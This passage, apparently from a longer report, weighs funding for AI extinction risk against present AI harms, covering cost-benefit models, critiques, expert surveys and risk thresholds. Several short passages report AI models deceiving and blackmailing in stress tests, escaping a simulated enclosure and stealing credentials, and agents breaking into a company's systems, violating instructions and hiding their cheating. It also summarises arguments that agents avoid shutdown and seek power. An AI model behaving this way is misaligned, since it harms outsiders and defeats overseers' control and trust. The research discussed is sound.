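Some arguments for spending heavily on extinction risk don't count future people. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Combining the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10 per cent), engineered pandemics (3 per cent) and nuclear war (5 per cent) gives a 17 per cent chance of such a catastrophe over a century. If that risk is spread evenly over the decades, each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a global catastrophe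 within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of protective measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and calculate what it would be worth.

- They assume that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of people, so this saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
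- The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
- They suppose that the government pays at once and gets the benefit only after ten years, and discount it by 7 per cent a year. That leaves $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test, and about 80 per cent of the years of life it saves would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, its benefits are more than twenty times its costs.

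The weakest number is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. They defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds like this one and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is a judgement about plausibility, and nobody has measured the effect. The package is also mostly about disease, with at most $10 billion going to measures against AI risk, so its overall result is little evidence about AI. But the same method can be applied to AI safety alone. On their figures, spending $10 billion on it would pay for itself if that lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about one in 65,000.

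In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones looks at AI alone and begins with a comparison to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those it threatened, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large.

In his model, a typical American divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. The right amount to spend on safety, relative to consumption, is the product of three things:

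effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious guess, and he assumes the risk is 1 per cent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01 by 1 per cent by 180 gives 1.8 per cent.

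The full model gives much higher figures than that rough calculation because it treats spending as more effective. Jones's baseline assumes that spending could remove at most half the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. It places no value on future generations.

| What changes from the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.8% |
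| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts, as large as the present one | 29.5% |

GDP is about $85,000 per person, so the baseline comes to more than $13,000 a year for every American. Jones calls such results stunning. He also ran ten million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2 per cent and the other main assumptions widely. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

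These proportions depend on the ranges Jones chose, which reflect uncertainty more than evidence. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. The model also assumes that companies will build advanced AI, so it cannot show whether governments should stop them.

Neither calculation directly compares existential risk with ordinary AI harms. In Jones's model, the money for safety comes out of people's consumption, such as cars and restaurant meals. Someone convinced by the model has a reason to spend far more on reducing existential risk, but not to take that money from work on ordinary harms such as biased hiring tools.

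### If the danger continues, the future is short

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Bostrom's argument has a problem even if future lives count in full. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise expected value, but argues that if humanity faces a high risk of extinction this century, it may well face a similar risk in later centuries. It would then be very unlikely to last a billion years.

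He starts from a simple model of Ord's. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, but if it is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999 centuries.

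Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival brings the value of this century, v, and of everything after it, v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so halving it is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it shortens the future that survivors can expect in the same proportion. If people measure progress in percentage points instead, a higher estimate of the risk lowers the value of the work. Removing one-tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2 per cent than when it is 20 per cent.

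Thorstad's model reduces the number of lives Programme B is expected to save, but the foundation's ranking stays the same, with B ahead of Programme A. If the risk is 20 per cent a century and a century of human life is worth 8.2 billion lives, surviving this century is worth five times that number, and Programme B saves 41,000 lives on average. That is a tiny fraction of the ten billion from Bostrom's estimate, but still eight times as many as Programme A saves. Thorstad's objection also does not affect Shulman and Thornley's argument or Jones's baseline, since neither relies on a long future.

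Thorstad checks whether a growing civilisation would restore the larger numbers, and finds that it does so only for people who think the risk is low. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the present one, the gain is fv/r. If value grows with the square of the century's number, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times as much, the gain is fv(2 − r)/r². At a risk of 20 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century of present-day life with linear growth and 4.5 centuries with the faster growth. At 0.2 per cent, it is worth 50 and 49,950 centuries.

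The best reply is that the danger may be temporary. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils" after they gain the power to destroy themselves and before they learn to control it. If humanity gets through, the risk falls and a very long future opens up. In Thorstad's version the risk is r for N centuries and much lower afterwards. Nearly all the gain from acting now is

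f × r(1 − r)^(N − 1) × the value of the safe future

The terms before the last multiplication sign give the extra chance of reaching safety. The table shows his results, in centuries of human life, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth. It assumes a risk of 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
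|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short, and the safety afterwards has to be nearly complete. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The person facing the weekend should do everything possible to survive until Monday. The person facing the year is almost certain to die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

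Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that it will, having shown in an economic model that a society spending its money optimally would put more into safety as it grew richer, and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Consumption causes the risk in that model, but Thorstad answers that the main dangers come more from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

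He leaves aside the argument that matters most here, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the risks. He says it raises too many questions for one paper. Leaving it out creates a large gap in a discussion of AI, because some of the people who most fear superintelligence expect its arrival to go permanently well or permanently badly. But permanent control by a single body could also have the cost that MacAskill and Assadi describe.

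A reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post on the same argument, raised another objection to the assumption of constant risk, which is that a population of 10^20 people should be much harder to wipe out than one of 10^10. Even someone who gives only a one-in-ten chance to the most favourable case in the table, and otherwise expects constant danger, should value the 10 per cent cut at about 16 centuries of human life. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors substantially lowers the leading estimates, perhaps far enough to threaten the moral case. How far they fall depends heavily on how likely people think the favourable cases are.

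### Should tiny probabilities decide?

A stranger stops a woman in the street and asks for ten dollars. He says that in return he will use magic to save 10^30 lives tomorrow. She is nearly certain that he is lying. But if she thinks there is even one chance in a billion billion that he is telling the truth, paying him saves a trillion lives on average, and she ought to give him the money before she gives to any charity. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on the existence of God. They use the term fanaticism for letting small probabilities of astronomical gains decide what to do.

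In his largest estimate, Bostrom calculates that there could be 10^52 lives of ordinary length if future minds run on computers. He gives this figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and concludes that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is still worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs actually give a number ten billion times larger. Since an error of this size doesn't affect his view that reducing existential risk is worth more, it is hard to see what evidence about the future population could change it.

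One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. A foundation that ignored probabilities of one in a million or less would turn down Programme B. It would also turn down every one of a thousand such programmes, even though together they could lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, as much as Shulman and Thornley's whole package. Most people don't live by such a threshold. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, and wearing a seat belt is sensible even though the average American's chance of dying there on any given day is only about one in three million.

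Programme B differs from the stranger's offer because the stranger's story is almost certainly false, while the risk of extinction from AI may be 1 per cent or more. If so, Programme B would make a small contribution to solving a large problem, as one nurse does in a vaccination campaign. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, similarly argues that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years, so the case for protecting the future need not depend on tiny probabilities.

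The charge of fanaticism is therefore serious for anyone who needs 10^52 future lives to justify a project, and much less so for Jones, whose baseline uses a 1 per cent risk and the lives of people who already exist. But the seat belt and the vaccination campaign have a record of results, and the foundation has none for Programme B. If somebody made up the one-in-a-million figure, the foundation's position is closer to the woman's.

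### Who bears the harm

Adding up lives also leaves out who loses them and who is responsible. When Amazon's experimental software marked down women's résumés, the possible loss to any one applicant was small compared with an extinction, even a very unlikely one. But an applicant rejected because of such a tool has a complaint against the company that used it, and a bigger problem elsewhere does not weaken that complaint. A judge would not dismiss a discrimination case because malaria kills more people. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors made this kind of complaint in 2023 when they wrote about exploited workers and data theft, accusing particular companies of profiting at the expense of particular people.

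The objection is stronger when the people already being harmed would also have to make sacrifices to protect the future. Shulman and Thornley write that a government that treated the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss might raise taxes on consumption and cut Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. It might also regulate new technology so cautiously that people alive today missed out on cures. They reject such a policy because voters would never accept it, and add that imposing it would be morally objectionable. They think the argument from future generations "overshoots" because it justifies extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk.

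Cost-benefit analysis raises problems of fairness. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts only American lives, although more than 95 per cent of the people at risk live elsewhere. Including other countries would strengthen the case for the package, and they say there are moral grounds for doing so. The calculation also values lives by what people are willing to pay to avoid danger, which depends partly on what they can afford. Agencies reduce this problem by using one average figure for everybody.

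Existential risk can also be a matter of justice, so justice does not automatically put ordinary harms first. If the builders of advanced AI are risking everyone's lives, most of the people exposed, such as a farmer in Malawi, never agreed to the risk and would get little of the profit. Still, some obligations fall outside the ranking altogether. A company that owes compensation to a rejected applicant can't settle the debt by donating to safety research, however many expected lives the donation saves. Expected value is a better guide for money that nobody is owed, such as a foundation's grants or a government's research budget.

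### What the next dollar buys

The biggest problem is not always the best one to fund. People who compare charitable causes often ask about importance (how much good solving the whole problem would do), tractability (how much of the problem extra work would solve) and neglectedness (how little others are already spending on it).

Jones's model shows how much tractability matters. Spending nothing is best when the following product is less than 1:

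share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove × years until the danger × what removing that risk is worth, in years of GDP

In his baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is well worth it. If money were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero, even though the risk of extinction and the value of the lives at stake would be unchanged.

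The same thing can happen in the foundation's choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that faulty hospital software will kill 20,000 people and that hardly anyone is working to fix it. Suppose also that the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, which amounts to 82 million deaths on average.

| | Hospital software | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives at stake | 20,000 | 82 million |
| Share of the problem that the first $100 million solves | One half | One ten-thousandth |
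| Lives saved by the first $100 million | 10,000 | 8,200 |
| Lives saved by the next $100 million | 5,000 | About 8,200 |

Extinction is more than four thousand times as large a problem as hospital software, but the first $100 million should go to hospital software because half of the software problem is easy to fix. The next $100 million should go to preventing extinction, because spending it on hospital software would fix only half of what remains, saving 5,000 lives. This is the choice between Programmes A and B that the foundation faced at the start.

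Work on extinction risk has diminishing returns too. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than a thousand people, and such an outbreak has a 10 per cent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and a global detection system would halve the second. Whichever measure comes first removes half a percentage point of risk, but the other then removes only a quarter of a point. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify paying for most of the useful work, and that a government willing to make extreme sacrifices for the future would gain little extra safety.

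How neglected a problem is can change quickly. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, but they based this on an estimate for 2020, when far fewer people worked on it. If spending has grown since then, extinction would be just as bad, but some of the easiest projects may already have been funded. To decide where the next dollar should go, donors need current spending figures for both ordinary harms and existential risk, and an idea of which projects still need money.

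## How much evidence existential risk needs before it takes priority

An expected value is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. For ordinary AI harms, people can often estimate that probability by counting cases. Amazon's engineers could look at the résumés their software marked down, and hospitals could compare the sepsis tool's alerts with the patients who fell ill. Nobody can count cases of human extinction, so the evidence that AI might cause it consists of arguments about how very capable systems would behave, expert forecasts, and laboratory tests on today's models.

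Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes disturbing tests at the AI company Anthropic, in which models behaved deceptively under stress testing and resorted to blackmail in simulated environments. In another experiment, a model that had been able to exploit flaws in its reward system during training broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to finish its task. Researchers designed these tests to find out what models do when they have certain goals and opportunities. The results show that present models can behave this way, but they fall far short of showing that a future model would take control of the world.

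Extinction would be just as bad however unlikely it was, so the lack of a record of harm hardly affects its moral weight. But an official who wants to move money or halt a training run has to give a reason, and usually the reason is such a record. If she insists on one, existential risk will always come last, because the decisive record would be the catastrophe itself. But accepting an argument alone would let anyone with a frightening enough story get priority.

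### What AI researchers say

The best-known survey comes from the research group AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

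The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes this wording from the survey's 2023 round. In the latest round, the average answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

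The median had been 5 per cent in 2023, but opinion may have changed less than this doubling suggests. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues reported that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in the 2023 round gave at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the wording. If most people answer in round numbers, the median can double when a small group changes its answer from 5 to 10 per cent.

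The same researchers worried more about ordinary harms. When asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 77 per cent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, but only 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Another survey, apparently the one from University College London, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and Portfolio reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

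A researcher can, without contradicting herself, give extinction a 5 per cent chance and name misinformation when asked what worries her most. She answers an open question with what comes to mind first, and gives a probability for extinction when a question mentions it. But anyone who ranked concerns by expected value would put a 5 per cent chance of extinction far above misinformation. Many respondents evidently rank them some other way, or don't take their own percentages that literally.

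The 2024 figures did not translate into support for a halt either. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent of respondents chose a slower pace, 34 per cent a faster one and 29 per cent the current one. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though they were answering a different question.

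Individual researchers have given higher or more specific estimates. In September 2026, after a colleague's public resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He called this a personal view and later said the risk from current models was low. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the estimate was "not unreasonable", according to the magazine *Prospect*.

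*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report from SMARTmania, covers interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research held with current and former staff of leading AI laboratories. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to be interviewed.

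### Comparing the numbers

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people can learn little from a probability of avoiding extinction unless they know the period it covers and the assumptions behind it. The estimates below cover different periods and outcomes and rest on different assumptions. Two come from *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and the last comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records).

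| Who | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | None in the wording | Median 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | All humans killed | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
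| Forecasting panel, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |

News reports easily lose such details. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave Hubinger's deadline correctly in its text, but the summary at the top changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

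The surveys show that the worry extends beyond a fringe. About half the respondents in a broad sample of published researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably under-represents people at frontier companies, who now publish less in the venues it used. But the low response rate could bias the results in either direction, and building AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting their effects on the world.

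The answers also depend heavily on wording. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. If experts' answers to two such similar questions can differ by half a century, it would be unwise to base a policy on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

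*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about AI safety, and the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right.

Even when forecasters agree, some may only be repeating others' estimates. Researchers put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers and reported a figure of 10 per cent, the same as the median of the latest human round. The models had presumably learned from text in which people already discussed such estimates, so their answers add little independent evidence.

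### The case against relying on them

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to guide policy. An insurer can price car insurance from records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from an exact model of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude.

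The newsletter Big Technology makes the same complaint more bluntly. It calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork that only looks mathematical, though it accepts that the people giving them are sincere. Events may never show who was right. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will not refute Hubinger's 10 per cent, because he also gave survival a chance of up to 90 per cent. The forecast about 50 deaths or $100 billion is easier to learn from, because the forecasters can be compared on many similar questions about events that do happen.

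The 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid* attacks the habit of quoting a "p(doom)", slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. Its two writers want people to look at the actual pathways to disaster instead. They admit that they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe.

One of the essay's examples is a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, which tested whether AI could cause extinction in various ways. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though a war might kill billions. It considered extinction through geoengineering plausible because AI might secretly produce very potent greenhouse gases in huge quantities. The essay asks why an AI that could take over so much industry unnoticed couldn't also make more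 warheads.

They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear holocaust would be unthinkable even if some people survived it. That is a good reason not to give extinction the unique status it has under Bostrom's maxipok rule. But it is a weak objection to Shulman and Thornley, whose calculation already includes catastrophes with billions of survivors.

The essay also points out that every high-profile incident involved models that developers were training or testing, and compares this to pushing a prototype aircraft to its limits in test flights. The comparison is too generous, because test flights aren't supposed to harm outsiders, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company, during a test.

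*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks of disasters short of extinction. On present trends, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures, only five stayed above that level, including inequality and unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks. These judgements also lack a long track record, but they suggest that the larger ordinary harms can rank alongside exotic ones even when experts rate risks by their chance of catastrophe.

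### The missing step in the power-seeking argument

A good enough argument could partly make up for the missing statistics. Thorstad examines one of the most prominent, which holds that AI systems will seek power whatever their goals are. In Carlsmith's version, it has six premises about the period up to 2070:

- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
- People will have strong incentives to build them.
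- Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans.
- The problem will grow until humanity is completely disempowered.
- That will be an existential catastrophe.

The third and fourth premises usually rest on "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same means of achieving them, such as power. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this last claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and finds that the leading arguments don't establish it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people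 and the rule of law.

One argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will give machines the wrong goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad described this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rejected it on sensible moral grounds. He thinks such systems understand instructions well enough that people don't need to give them such crude goals.

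GPT-4o's response shows that it could produce an appropriate answer, which is weaker evidence about what an agent would do. The Breakthrough Journal describes how the agents that attacked Hugging Face violated their instructions and covered up their cheating. But they were trying to succeed at a test. Their behaviour supports the claim that agents sometimes pursue goals in harmful ways, but it falls far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

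Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something similar mathematically in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. Thorstad describes an agent that can enter either of two rooms or switch itself off for good. It values being off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it switches itself off. If someone shuffles these values among the states, the 3 usually lands on a different state, and the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that options leading to more possible futures tend to be best under most such shuffles. They conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

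Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most agents will go there and stay. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do. He prefers the second explanation, because training doesn't assign values by shuffling them among outcomes. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those values could be swapped, but that doesn't make him likely to rob her.

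These objections weaken the argument without showing that its conclusion is false. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents, and if companies build many thousands of them, a few dangerous ones might be enough to cause a catastrophe. But estimating how likely those few are brings back the problem of unreliable probabilities. Thorstad thinks unprecedented international concern needs "a correspondingly strong argument", and that nobody has yet supplied one.

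### Why the bar might be lower

The philosopher Huw Price takes almost the opposite view in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms so that it rarely misses a heart attack, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it rarely convicts an innocent one. Both require more evidence for the conclusion that would do more damage if it were wrong.

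His main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned for hours that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and their managers overruled them. The shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed afterwards estimated the risk at about one in 100.

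With billions of lives at stake from AI, Price suggests starting from commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in every 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The comparison is awkward because airlines reached that rate partly by studying crashes, and the worry about AI is that nobody could study the failure afterwards. But Price cares less about the exact figure than about who bears the burden of proof. He argues that people who want to dismiss existential risk need to be extremely sure they are right, and he thinks that *Nature*'s editors, who had called such warnings fearmongering, could not have been that sure.

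Under Price's rule, people should also listen to experts, but they can be hard to identify. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas AI researchers, as Price acknowledges, are warning about machines that don't exist yet. The linguist Emily Bender complains in *Prospect* that news coverage treats industry insiders as the experts and ignores the industry's critics.

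Price considers two objections. The first is that the probabilities are imprecise. He replies that risk managers often have to work with rough judgements, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The second is Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities matter, someone could rule out almost any action by telling a sufficiently terrible story about it. He answers that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. This relies on the same estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider ungrounded, so it persuades only people who already give those estimates some credit. Price's weaker claim, that nobody has shown the probability to be negligible, is more persuasive.

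### A threshold for acting

A simple formula makes Price's rule more precise. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p. Doing nothing then costs pL on average, so the precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C. The break-even probability is

p = C/L

If a life is worth $10 million, a $100,000 check of a piece of hospital software is worthwhile when it has at least a 1 per cent chance of preventing a death. At the same value per life, the deaths of 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, so a $10 billion research programme that removed the risk of extinction would be worthwhile even if that risk were only one in 330,000.

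No programme of that size would remove the whole risk. If a programme removes a share s of the risk, the threshold rises to C/(sL). If $10 billion removes only 1 per cent of the risk, the threshold is about 0.03 per cent. Even someone who thinks Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high should fund that programme.

Halting AI development is different because C now includes everything people would have gained from the technology. Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-year halt costs the United States 5 per cent of GDP each year, or $14 trillion in all, and delays medical advances that would have saved a million American lives, valued at another $10 trillion.

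| Precaution | Cost (C) | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $10 billion | 1% | 0.03% |
| Ten-year halt that most countries respect | $24 trillion | 50% | 1.5% |
| Ten-year halt that most countries ignore | $24 trillion | 10% | 7.3% |

The decision on the research programme is the same whether the true risk is 1 or 10 per cent, but the decision on the halt that most countries ignore depends on which it is. An official who relied only on AI Impacts' medians would have rejected that halt on the 2023 figure of 5 per cent and ordered it on the 2024 figure of 10 per cent. She would also be misusing the survey, because its question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive. The $24 trillion figure is as much a guess as the 10 per cent.

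A permanent ban could forfeit far more value. Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe. If a ban forfeited half as much value as extinction would, even a perfectly effective ban would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 50 per cent. Adding future generations wouldn't necessarily help, because they would lose the benefits of AI too, which raises C as well as L. A pause with a clear end forfeits much less, but it has to leave the world safer when development resumes.

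The low bar therefore applies mainly to cheap precautions such as research, monitoring and drawing up rules in advance. Price asks institutions only to take the risk seriously, and he recommends that people working on present harms cooperate with those working on future ones.

### Which premises divide the two sides

Better evidence would do little to bring the two sides together if they disagreed mainly about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out whether they do by analysing what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break each argument into premises, sort these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, and find where opposing arguments conflict.

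Researchers paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of pairs. Claims about causes accounted for 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements and forecasts for 26 per cent, both well above their share of the premises. Claims about current facts accounted for 19 per cent, about half their share of the premises, and claims about values accounted for 11 per cent.

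The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether countermeasures would prevent it. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies, and good AI systems to protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of errors for a century or more while rewriting itself. He also doubts that past countermeasures are any guide to a failure that nobody can recover from.

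Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but their check didn't cover how the models had classified the disagreements. The podcast leans towards science and technology, which may make values seem less important than they are. Koçak and colleagues found more disputes over values when guests discussed AI companions, but that sample was small and the difference could be due to chance.

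More importantly for the ranking, they compared people who fear existential catastrophe with people who don't. Someone who wants biased hiring tools fixed first may agree with Yampolskiy about the danger and still think that a company's obligation to the applicants it rejected comes before safety research that might not work. Evidence about the pace of AI progress, or about whether people can contain AI failures, could bring LeCun and Yampolskiy closer together, but it wouldn't settle whether that obligation should come first.

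## Whether fixing today's problems also reduces existential risk

Ranking two concerns matters most when money spent on one does nothing for the other. The foundation in the earlier example had to choose between Programme A, which repaired hospital software and saved 5,000 lives, and Programme B, which lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million and so saved 8,200 lives on average. Suppose it could instead fund Programme C, which would develop tools for finding out why an AI system made a decision. For the same price, the tools would save 4,000 hospital patients and lower the chance of extinction by one in two million. Someone who dismisses extinction risk would value Programme C at 4,000 lives, somewhat less than Programme A. Someone who accepts the estimates would value it at 8,100, almost as much as Programme B. Both could therefore accept Programme C as a compromise, even though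 they disagree about whether A or B is better.

Real work on AI resembles Programme C only if present harms contribute to existential risk or the same methods help with both. The fixes also have to keep working as AI systems become more capable. Even then, the overlap would mostly ease disagreements over funding. People who agree to fund a tool that explains an AI system's decisions may still disagree about whether a regulator should have the power to stop a training run.

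### Present AI as a risk factor

AI could make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) considers how AI that exists now, or that engineers already know how to build, might worsen dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The term "risk factor" comes from Toby Ord and means a situation that may not threaten humanity's future by itself but raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to develop or use weapons they otherwise would not.

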